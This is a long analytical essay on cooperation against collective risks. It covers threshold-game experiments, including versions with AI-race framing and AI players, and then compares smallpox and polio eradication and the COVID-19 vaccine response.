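In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that did not guarantee safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was 140 to 160, only five chips wider at each end, no group avoided disaster.

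The break came where the model predicted, which is impressive, but the evidence is thinner than two papers suggest. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results in every figure both papers give, so the second paper probably reuses those games. The samples are also small. Eight successes in ten groups are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, and none in ten with a rate as high as 30 percent.

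Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a more lifelike version of Milinski's game, played by 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Six players again contributed over ten rounds, but they could also exchange proposals and pledges, and a group that fell short lost 90 percent of its remaining money. When players knew the threshold was $120, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 percent. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, the chance was 42 percent. Some groups that began with this wide range received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed it. The chance was 38 percent when the new range was $84 to $156 and 61 percent when it was $108 to $132, but the increase from 42 to 61 percent was not statistically significant.

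So uncertainty did less damage here than in Magdeburg. This was partly because, with a range starting at zero, every dollar gave some protection, whereas the Magdeburg students got none from their first 100 chips. The players were also more generous, contributing an average of $101 when the threshold was uncertain. Playing over several rounds may help, since people can see whether others keep their word.

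The groups that received the narrow warning could have guaranteed their safety by reaching $132, or $22 per member. Most instead aimed for the middle of the range, at $20 per member, which left them with about an even chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten contributed enough to be certain of avoiding it.

An uncertain threshold still seems better for cooperation than no threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing only gradual damage.

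### Unequal players, talk and penalties

The players in these games started with equal resources, unlike countries. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's 90 percent version and compared it with groups whose members started with sums from €20 to €60. Unequal starting sums led players to divide the work unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

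Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011) that created the inequality during the game. For the first three of ten rounds, a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. When the players could choose for themselves, the richer ones, who had paid nothing, still paid much less. But groups that could announce their intended contributions in rounds 4 and 7 succeeded far more often, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them.

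*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when the groups were culturally mixed. The messages worked by keeping willing players contributing while the group was behind. Committed free riders did not change their behaviour. The paper advises climate negotiators to build on existing goodwill before trying to convert sceptics.

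In their review of earlier work, Barrett and Dannenberg note that talk works much less reliably when players gain by breaking their word, but that it helps when combined with punishment. Players in their own experiment could not punish each other, but the payoffs can be used to calculate how large a penalty would have to be. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, an expensive chip returns €0.20 on €1, so a fine of just over €0.80 for each chip withheld would make full contribution stable. If the range is 140 to 160, a fine of just over €0.20 would be enough. Reducing scientific uncertainty about a threshold can therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, even if enforcement is still needed.

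### Versions about AI, and with AI players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is the closest laboratory test of the race models. It paired up 338 people, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict behaviour. In an analysis not planned in advance, people were substantially more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

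In this game, unlike the climate games, a reckless player endangers only their own prize. The game is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if one developer's mistake could ruin everybody, though it is good evidence that they copy a rival's recklessness.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five commercial AI models play Milinski's game in groups of six, with the risk of loss ranging from zero to certainty. Four of the five contributed about a fair share at every risk above zero, whereas human groups had responded strongly to the risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. Several correctly identified the strategy that would earn more but kept contributing the same amount. Contributing exactly the fair share left no margin for error. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite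 always reached the target, but when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, replaced one of the six players, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in AI development races and found that a model could recite the rules well but still track the state of the race and work out expected payoffs poorly. For now, simulations with AI players are a poor substitute for experiments with people, though they may be more useful as a warning about delegating negotiations to such systems.

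### From students to states

The Australian players took home $20.15 on average, and all but one of the 20 related experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list used students, for whom losing €15 means losing an evening's pay. Ministers spend public money on dangers that may arrive after they leave office, and voters and industries can punish them for doing so. The players also accepted the odds because they watched the wheel spin, whereas governments can dispute the science, and some have a motive to do so.

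Experimenters have tried to make these games less artificial. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, linked their game to purchases of real carbon offsets. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses games in Spain that lasted 28 days, with one round a day. But each day had its own threshold and loss, so nobody had to make sacrifices for weeks to avoid a disaster at the end.

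Some of the differences should make cooperation easier for states, which deal with each other for decades and can retaliate in trade or diplomacy. In a statement published by the EfD Initiative, the experimenters acknowledged that climate negotiations are more complex than their game but said the basic incentive problem is the same. They also point out that, after the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, countries pledged less than their own 2°C goal required, much as the players did. This parallel is weak support for their claim, because ordinary free riding would produce the same shortfall without any threshold.

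We can therefore learn almost nothing from the success rates about how often states would succeed. The direction of the effects is a better guide, because it follows from incentives that do not depend on whether the players are students or finance ministers. But it also depends on the cost of avoiding disaster, which in Magdeburg was about a third of what the disaster would have cost each player. If that cost had been higher than the loss, an exact threshold would not have helped.

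### Which findings would help

Evidence that a danger is real should help where people think it unlikely, since Milinski's groups did much better when the risk of loss was 90 percent than when it was 10 percent. More exact estimates of the damage seem to add little once people accept that it exceeds the cost of prevention. In the 2012 games, even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice a player's fair share of the cost of prevention, €5.25, so players had no reason to care exactly how large the loss would be.

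Locating the danger line can do much more, but only if the estimate is precise. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but did not save any group. Funders who hope climate research will change the negotiations should therefore ask how far the range can realistically shrink. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past at between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They also warn that early warning signals may fail, or come so late that few immediate options remain besides adaptation and geoengineering. Such research can still be worth funding because it helps countries prepare.

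For AI, the equivalent would be evidence that human control fails at a particular, measurable level of capability. If researchers can say only that the danger lies somewhere in the next several generations of systems, each developer can hope that its own next step is safe, as the students could when the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200. Seeing what rivals are doing might also help, provided that they are mostly showing restraint, because people in the AI race experiment copied reckless behavior too.

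## Smallpox and polio eradication compared

The laboratory groups did best when they knew the exact threshold for danger, and eradication gives governments an equally exact threshold of zero cases in every country. Eradication is also a weakest-link good, so one country's failure can prevent success for all the others. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, counted seven global eradication programmes. Only the smallpox campaign, which D. A. Henderson had directed, had succeeded. The polio campaign began in 1988, was supposed to finish by 2000 and is still running.

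The histories of smallpox and polio eradication give reasons to doubt the common view that both campaigns had a proven vaccine and needed only good organisation to deliver it.

### From an old vaccine to the last case of smallpox

*Smallpox*, Small's (2011) review of two histories of the eradication campaign, reports that smallpox infected almost every child in large cities and killed about 30 percent of them. It puts the disease's twentieth-century death toll at more than half a billion, while *40 Years without Smallpox* puts it at 300 million. Doctors had a vaccine throughout the century, since Edward Jenner had introduced one in 1796. The Soviet Union, where vaccination was compulsory, had eliminated smallpox by 1936, and many other developed countries had done so by 1950.

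The same vaccine worked badly in hot countries with few clinics. Until the 1960s it was usually a weak liquid that heat spoiled within days, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in Britain developed a commercially practical way to freeze-dry it. The dried vaccine survived more than a month at 37°C, so vaccinators could carry it unrefrigerated to remote villages.

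In 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just returned to the World Health Organization (WHO) after years of absence, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox. The other members were glad to have the Soviet Union back and approved the idea by acclamation at the next annual assembly, but they contributed little money, and little happened for seven years. WHO was already spending a fifth or more of its funds on malaria eradication, which was failing, and its director general thought that no disease could be eradicated. In 1966, after three days of debate, the assembly approved a ten-year smallpox eradication plan that would cost WHO $2.4 million a year. The plan received 60 votes and needed 58.

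American support for smallpox eradication grew out of a US aid agency plan to spend $7 million on measles vaccination in West Africa. Henderson, then at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), objected that measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not afford to continue once the Americans left. Smallpox vaccine cost a cent or two. He and his colleagues proposed a combined programme in 18 countries for $35 million over five years, and President Johnson accepted it in full. According to Henderson, the support of those 18 countries made WHO's approval of the global eradication plan certain. If he is right, the American money helped win a very close vote as well as paying for vaccinations. The Soviet Union had put eradication on the agenda, the United States paid for the first large trial of it, and WHO then chose an American to lead the global programme.

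When the global programme began in 1967, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries. More than 40 laboratories were making vaccine, and independent tests suggested that at least 80 percent of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. Consultants wrote a production manual, UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the required standard. The programme also adopted the bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs and uses a quarter of the usual dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day, with a success rate above 95 percent.

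The strategy also changed. The original goal was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the West and Central African campaign. In eastern Nigeria, Bill Foege, a missionary with CDC training, showed that it was much better to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* describes how Henderson adopted this approach, known as ring vaccination or surveillance and containment. It suited smallpox because every patient had a recognisable rash. In Indonesia, a worker could locate outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of a child with smallpox and asking who looked like that.

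In India, reports of smallpox cases passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late to contain the outbreak, if they arrived at all. The programme therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and later every house, in repeated ten-day sweeps. The early sweeps found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

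Henderson nevertheless considered the vaccine and the needle even more important than containment. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with the better vaccine before they could set up a containment system, which supports his view. India's experience suggests that a crowded country with a highly mobile population needed both better vaccination and containment.

By 1973 only five countries still had endemic smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980. WHO's planned contribution over ten years and the American grant for West Africa add up to $59 million, excluding other donations and the affected countries' own spending. The failed malaria campaign had cost more than $2.5 billion. Henderson thought that any of several obstacles could have stopped the smallpox campaign.

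### Polio's fall and its missed deadlines

Polio mostly affects young children and can paralyse them permanently. In 1988, when it was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, WHO's members launched the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). Its partners include WHO, UNICEF, CDC and the service club Rotary International. The members were confident because countries in the Americas had vaccinated all their young children on single national days and were close to eliminating the disease. Henderson called the decision "an emotional rather than a rational" one, because it came without a plan or a budget.

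The campaign has still prevented a great deal of paralysis. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that the number of countries with endemic wild virus fell from 20 in 2000 to six in 2003 and three in 2014. Nigeria has since left the list, leaving only Afghanistan and Pakistan. Two of the three types of wild virus, types 2 and 3, have been eradicated.

Type 1 has been harder to eradicate. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2025) lists 33 wild cases in 2018, 176 in 2019, 140 in 2020, 6 in 2021, 30 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 99 in 2024. By 2013 the programme had extended its deadline five times. The Independent Monitoring Board's *Thirteenth Report* (2016) measured progress against a new deadline of December 2016, but before the Board published it, investigators found two cases in Borno, Nigeria. The country had detected no wild virus in 2015, but there was almost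 no surveillance that year in areas under insurgent control.

More recent targets have also moved. In July 2024, the aim was to stop wild polio and certify its eradication by 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024). WHO's statement of the committee's forty-third meeting (2025) gave the date as 2027. Pakistan plans to stop transmission by the end of 2027.

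Polio is much harder to track than smallpox because most infections leave no visible sign. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects and type 2 about one in 2,000. After 1,000 infections, the chance that the virus has paralysed nobody is under 1 percent for type 1 but about 61 percent for type 2. Health workers therefore also test sewage, but they can still miss an outbreak. In Sudan, wild virus once circulated undetected for up to five years.

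Afghanistan had 42 wild polio cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). At one case for every 200 infections, that implies about 8,400 infected people. Pakistan's cases fell from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. It had 11 cases in 2026 by 1 December, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). Together, the two countries had at least 53 cases in 2026, already more than their 52 in 2025.

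VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) links the Afghan increase to the Taliban's September 2024 ban on house-to-house vaccination, after which parents had to bring their children to mosques and other fixed sites. Afghan health authorities blame refugees returning from Pakistan. The case counts are inconclusive. Afghanistan had 25 cases in 2024 and 21 in 2025, so cases did not jump immediately after the ban, but a delayed rise would be plausible because unprotected children accumulate over time. Pakistan's falling numbers weaken the refugee explanation, unless many families came from the few districts where the virus still circulates.

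### Outbreaks that the vaccine started

The polio programme relied on the oral vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap, needs no syringe, and can spread from vaccinated children to others and immunise them. But the weakened virus is genetically unstable. If it spreads for long enough in a poorly vaccinated community, it can regain the ability to paralyse and start an outbreak. Such outbreaks are therefore most likely where campaigns miss the most children.

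The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot do this. In 2013 Henderson put its cost at at least 20 times that of the oral vaccine. It does not spread protection to unvaccinated neighbours. It is also less effective at preventing gut infection, so a child protected from paralysis may still pass on the virus.

By 2015 wild poliovirus type 2 was gone, and the type 2 part of the oral vaccine seemed to be doing more harm than good. Within two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3. They were also supposed to add at least one dose of the injected vaccine to protect children against type 2 paralysis. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, declared the effort a success (*Study shows “the switch” was a success*).

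Eight years later, Sutter and Natalia Molodecky reviewed the results for GPEI and reached the opposite conclusion, writing in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024) that "the switch was a failure". Vaccine-derived type 2 virus had appeared in 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, compared with 318 cases in the six years or so before the switch. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. The early reviews had mostly assessed whether countries carried out the planned steps, whereas the 2024 review assessed whether the outbreaks had stopped.

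Children born after the switch grew up without gut immunity to type 2. Stopping an outbreak meant bringing back live type 2 vaccine, which protected the children vaccinators reached but could start new outbreaks among those they missed. Pakistan and Syria stopped their early outbreaks with large, repeated campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) did not, and in the fourth year after the switch cases rose from 84 to 544.

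Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame slow, undersized responses and leaders who failed to see how serious the problem had become. In that fourth year, 42 percent of detections occurred outside the provinces where countries had recently vaccinated, and for 44 percent the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters learned of the virus. Some countries had delayed because they were waiting for a safer vaccine.

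That vaccine, a redesigned type 2 oral vaccine called nOPV2, is less likely to revert to a dangerous form. WHO authorised it for emergency use in 2020, and TV360 Nigeria reports that health workers have since given more than two billion doses. Even so, new outbreaks have continued. Type 2 cases fell from 448 in 2024 to 136 by September 2025, according to GPEI (2025), but the decline may have stalled. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) counted 130 vaccine-derived cases of all types by 26 August 2026, compared with 129 at the same point a year earlier.

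### Side by side

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Every patient had a visible rash | One paralysed person per 200 infections with type 1, or 2,000 with type 2 |
| Vaccine | One dose, stable in heat, leaves a mark that shows it worked | Several doses, needs to stay cold, and can start outbreaks |
| Finding the virus | House searches and questions to schoolchildren | Laboratory tests of patients and sewage |
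| Organisation | Strong central direction, with methods that changed as field staff learned | Large partnership that was slow to correct its outbreak response |
| Access | Civil war in Ethiopia, and Somali officials who hid cases | Taliban ban on house visits, blocked access in northern Yemen, attacks on teams in Pakistan |
| Consent | Widespread fear of the disease, though some communities resisted | Low priority in many poor countries, rumours, and fatigue after repeated campaigns |

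Smallpox teams also met resistance, and cultural factors feature prominently in *Vaccine hesitancy and other obstacles to COVID-19 control* (Davis, 2021), a review of publications by the campaign's leaders. But one successful smallpox vaccination protected a person for many years, while polio teams must keep returning to the same families. Memish and Ahmed (2026) write in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* that repeated campaigns frustrate parents who lack other basic services. Militants in Pakistan spread the false claim that the vaccine is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children, and gunmen have killed police officers guarding vaccinators.

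### Whether organisation was the only obstacle

The Soviet Union and other developed countries showed that the old vaccine could eliminate smallpox where a government had enough staff and clinics. Freeze-drying and the bifurcated needle mattered because they reduced the organisation a country needed, so a government that could not run a chain of refrigerators or train thousands of nurses could still succeed.

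The claim is mostly right about wild poliovirus. The oral vaccine eliminated it from the Americas, India and Africa, so a working method exists, and the remaining problem in Afghanistan and Pakistan is mainly reaching children. The claim is much less accurate about vaccine-derived outbreaks. Of the 26 separate outbreak strains detected in the DRC after the switch, 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. A more stable vaccine would have prevented many of them.

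Molodecky and Sutter's method also makes organisation look more important than it was. If virus turned up in a province that had held at least two recent campaigns, they counted it as a failure of campaign quality, even if the vaccine itself had started a new outbreak there. This is defensible, because better campaigns would have left fewer children for the vaccine virus to infect, but it hides the vaccine's own contribution. Sarewitz and Nelson praised vaccines for having most of the solution in the vial, but oral polio vaccine can also cause new outbreaks.

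The bottleneck seems to have changed since then. GPEI's latest certification report, *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026), describes nOPV2 supplies as stable and lists money and campaign quality as the limits on outbreak response. In northern Yemen, where an outbreak has paralysed 450 children, even a perfect vaccine would help little until the authorities let vaccinators in.

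Two campaigns cannot show how much each factor contributed. Smallpox was more visible and had a better vaccine, and its campaign adapted faster, so nobody can tell how well its managers would have coped with polio. Two cases are also too few to give a success rate for eradication. The other failures on Henderson's list, such as malaria and yellow fever, are a better warning to anyone planning a new campaign. Smallpox and polio were both old diseases that already had vaccines, so neither case shows how quickly the world could respond to a new one.

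### What money, research and advocacy bought

Money worked best when a country was willing to act and had a suitable tool. The clearest example is the American grant for West Africa, where some of the world's poorest health systems eliminated smallpox faster than the planners had expected. Polio funding still buys a lot of protection. Japan's 2026 grant to Pakistan of $4.3 million will pay for more than 28 million doses, about 15 cents each, according to Arab News' *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan’s anti-polio campaign* (2026). Delivery costs more, since every national campaign in Pakistan needs over 400,000 workers.

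Funding for polio eradication is now shrinking. GPEI cut its 2026 budget by 30 percent and in October 2025 had a gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029, mainly because the United States and other rich countries had reduced foreign aid (Rigby 2025, *Ending polio still possible, health officials say*). Donors pledged $1.9 billion that December, but in October 2026 WHO's regional director for Africa said that vaccination rounds needed in the DRC were still unfunded (Ake 2026, *World Polio Day*). Britain has decided to end its direct funding, although doctors warn that the virus is turning up more often in sewers while vaccination rates fall (Levin 2026, *World Polio Day*). Rich countries' self-interest in ending polio everywhere was evidently not enough to prevent these cuts. Extra money would probably achieve more in the DRC, where health workers could use it at once, than in northern Yemen.

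Research produced the freeze-dried vaccine and nOPV2, and some of the most useful research took place in the field. Foege's fieldwork changed the whole smallpox strategy without a new product. Countries that waited for nOPV2 gave the poliovirus more time to spread.

The 1958 Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox won a resolution but hardly any money, and progress had to wait for a budget and a plan. Rotary's advocacy for polio eradication was more effective because it brought its own funds, more than $3 billion so far by its president's account (UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026)). Henderson pointed out, however, that polio was not among the 20 or 25 most serious health problems in most developing countries when the campaign began. Industrialised countries were the most worried about it, but the campaign depends on parents and health workers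 in countries with more urgent needs. He also warned that governments find it hard to leave an eradication programme once they have joined, and that the more they have invested, the worse failure looks.

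## COVID-19 as a natural test of pandemic defence

Unlike smallpox and polio, COVID-19 was a new disease, and it tested how fast scientists and governments could respond. Its virus, SARS-CoV-2, appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and reached almost every country within months. Countries with very different institutions faced it at about the same time, so researchers can compare their results, although this was not a randomised experiment.

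### 326 days from genome to vaccine

Chinese researchers published the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence, on 11 January 2020. The first two vaccines that American regulators authorised used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The American company Moderna made one, and Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech made the other. Each consists of mRNA wrapped in tiny particles of fat. The recipient's cells use the mRNA to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The table shows when the faster of the two vaccines reached each step.

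| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design settled (Moderna) | 13 January | 2 |
| First trial dose (Moderna) | 16 March | 65 |
| Large trials begin (both) | 27 July | 198 |
| First efficacy result (Pfizer) | 9 November | 303 |
| First authorisation, in Britain (Pfizer) | 2 December | 326 |

Testing took most of the remaining time after the two-day design. The large trials needed 105 days to produce a result because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. In Pfizer's final analysis, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 in the equally large vaccinated group, for an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's was 94.1 percent, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*.

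Vaccines usually took several years to develop, and few people expected COVID-19 vaccines to arrive as quickly as they did. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from March 2020, pointed out that no mRNA vaccine had ever reached the market and that safety evaluation might therefore take longer.

### Why it was fast

Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. SARS-CoV-2 resembles the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and uses a similar "spike" protein to enter human cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. Researchers working on MERS had found that replacing two of the protein's amino acids holds it in that shape, and Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same change in their vaccines.

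The mRNA method also saved time, because a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the sequence and keeping most of the process. But it did not guarantee success. The German company CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which also targeted the spike protein, had an efficacy of only 48 percent. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* describes how developers were pursuing nearly every known type of vaccine at once. Because they were trying so many types, one disappointing result did little harm worldwide.

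Public money then let companies prepare for large-scale production while trials were still running. Firms usually wait for trial results before paying for this, since most candidates fail. In July 2020 the US government agreed to buy 100 million Pfizer doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised them. It also paid for Moderna's trials and for expanding its production. As a hypothetical example, a firm that would earn $1 billion from a $500 million factory if its vaccine succeeded should build early only if the chance of success is at least 50%. If earlier vaccination is worth $20 billion to the public, a government should pay for the factory even if that chance is only 2.5%.

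*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) counted at least $31.9 billion in American public spending on these vaccines up to March 2022. Only $337 million of it, about 1 percent, was spent before the pandemic. Without the research this early money paid for, the later spending could not have bought a vaccine so quickly, although nobody could have known beforehand which projects would matter.

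### Where the technology fell short

Early COVID-19 testing failed in the United States. The CDC sent laboratories a test in early February 2020, but one of its components gave false positives. Other laboratories could not freely use their own tests until regulators relaxed the rules on 29 February. German scientists had published a working test in mid-January, so the failure was largely an implementation gap.

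COVID-19 was hard to contain because people could spread it without symptoms. Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, estimated that 59 percent of transmission came from people who had no symptoms yet or never developed any. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, isolating everyone the moment symptoms began would still leave 2.5 × 0.59, or about 1.5, new infections per case, and the outbreak would keep growing. Smallpox did not pose this problem because people who could spread it usually had a visible rash.

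Health authorities were also slow to recognise that the virus spreads through the air. In March 2020 one member of an American choir came to rehearsal with symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 people there fell ill. Later that month WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and took more than a year to clearly reverse that advice. Meanwhile, many institutions disinfected surfaces with money they could have spent on ventilation.

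The vaccines protected people from death much better than from infection. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron Variant* (Andrews et al., 2022) found that two Pfizer doses gave 65.5 percent protection against symptomatic Omicron after two to four weeks, but only 8.8 percent after 25 weeks. Like the injected polio vaccine, the vaccines could save a patient without stopping the patient from infecting others. A high vaccination rate therefore could not end the pandemic, and the argument for getting vaccinated to protect others became weaker.

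### Late action, unequal supply and refusal

WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO concluded that too many governments then waited through February to see what would happen. Staying at home needed no new technology, and Britain's public inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 percent of the total.

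Vaccine supply was a collective-action problem. COVAX, a scheme run by WHO and two partner organisations, was meant to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together, so that no country would depend on a single candidate. Each rich government could protect its own voters sooner by signing a private contract, and most did. Canada's orders and options would have covered its population about five times over. On 18 January 2021, WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had given 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given 25 doses in total.

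COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth only in January 2022. It relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped exports when its own cases soared. COVAX could not penalise countries that bought vaccines outside the scheme, just as the Kyoto Protocol could not penalise countries that stayed out of it.

Vaccine refusal also led to many deaths. KFF, an American health research organisation, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 adult deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022.

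### Deaths averted, and deaths that sharing would have averted

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. It estimates that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 14.4 million if official death counts are right. It also estimates that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every low-income country had reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore et al., 2022) estimates that 1.3 million more people would have survived if countries had shared all doses by need.

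Such models depend heavily on what they assume people would have done without a vaccine. If people had stayed at home more, fewer would have died, and the vaccines would have averted fewer deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, used a simpler calculation with more cautious assumptions and estimated that vaccines averted 2.5 million deaths over more than four years. The estimates differ by a factor of about eight, though both studies find a large benefit.

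### Preparedness scores and trust

Before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index rated the readiness of 195 countries based on their laboratories, laws, hospitals and emergency plans. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* mentions that the United States came first. The country then lost more than a million people to COVID-19, and its death rate was higher than that of most other rich countries.

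*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and trust in other people were associated with fewer infections. If these associations were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections by about 13 percent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40 percent.

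A plausible explanation is that the scores measured countries' capacity but not whether they would use it. Multiplying the factors as before gives 0.27 for a country that has 90 percent of the necessary capacity and uses 30 percent of it, and 0.40 for one that has half the necessary capacity and uses 80 percent of it.

But other studies have found different results. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, found that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths above the number normally expected, after adjusting for age. *The trouble with trust* (Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, 2020) examined 84 countries early in the pandemic and found that confidence in state institutions was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in other people was associated with more.

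Such regressions, which estimate how one factor varies with another while holding some others constant, have serious limits here. There are fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in population age, wealth, climate, travel and luck, often in ways that researchers cannot measure. Under-counting deaths can even reverse a result. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but the better-prepared one records 90 percent of its deaths and the other records 30 percent, the better-prepared country appears to have three times the death rate. Both large studies tried to correct for under-counting, but the corrections are also estimates.

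It is also uncertain whether trust helps control epidemics by making people follow advice, or whether competent governments both earn trust and control epidemics. Survey answers may be less honest where criticising the government is dangerous. Even if trust matters, a health ministry can learn little from a country average about how to raise it. These studies are therefore a good reason to doubt that laboratories and plans are enough, but they provide only weak support for funding a campaign to increase trust.

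### The pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not in force. They had postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Canadian article hostile to the agreement, describes the proposed exchange, in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their production, at least half of it as a donation.

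The annex was due in May 2026, but a ninth round of talks ended that November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds will take place before then, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026).

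Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want companies to be able to read the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then have to hand over their data first and trust the companies, because they could not trace which one had used the data and owed them vaccines. They have in mind the precedent of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine Indonesia expected it could not afford. A narrower WHO agreement on influenza followed in 2011.

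Tracking users would solve this, but any paperwork that delays access would also slow vaccine development, since Moderna settled its vaccine design two days after the unrestricted publication of the virus's genome. Advance contracts with manufacturers could avoid the delay. The United States, home to Moderna and Pfizer, left WHO in January 2026, which makes it harder to bring in the most important manufacturers.

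### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that meeting this goal in 2020 would have averted about 8.3 million more deaths, several times the estimate for sharing the existing doses fairly. Sharing redistributes protection, whereas an earlier vaccine protects people before the largest waves. The comparison assumes that factories and health services would have kept up. An early vaccine that went only to rich countries would have saved far fewer lives.

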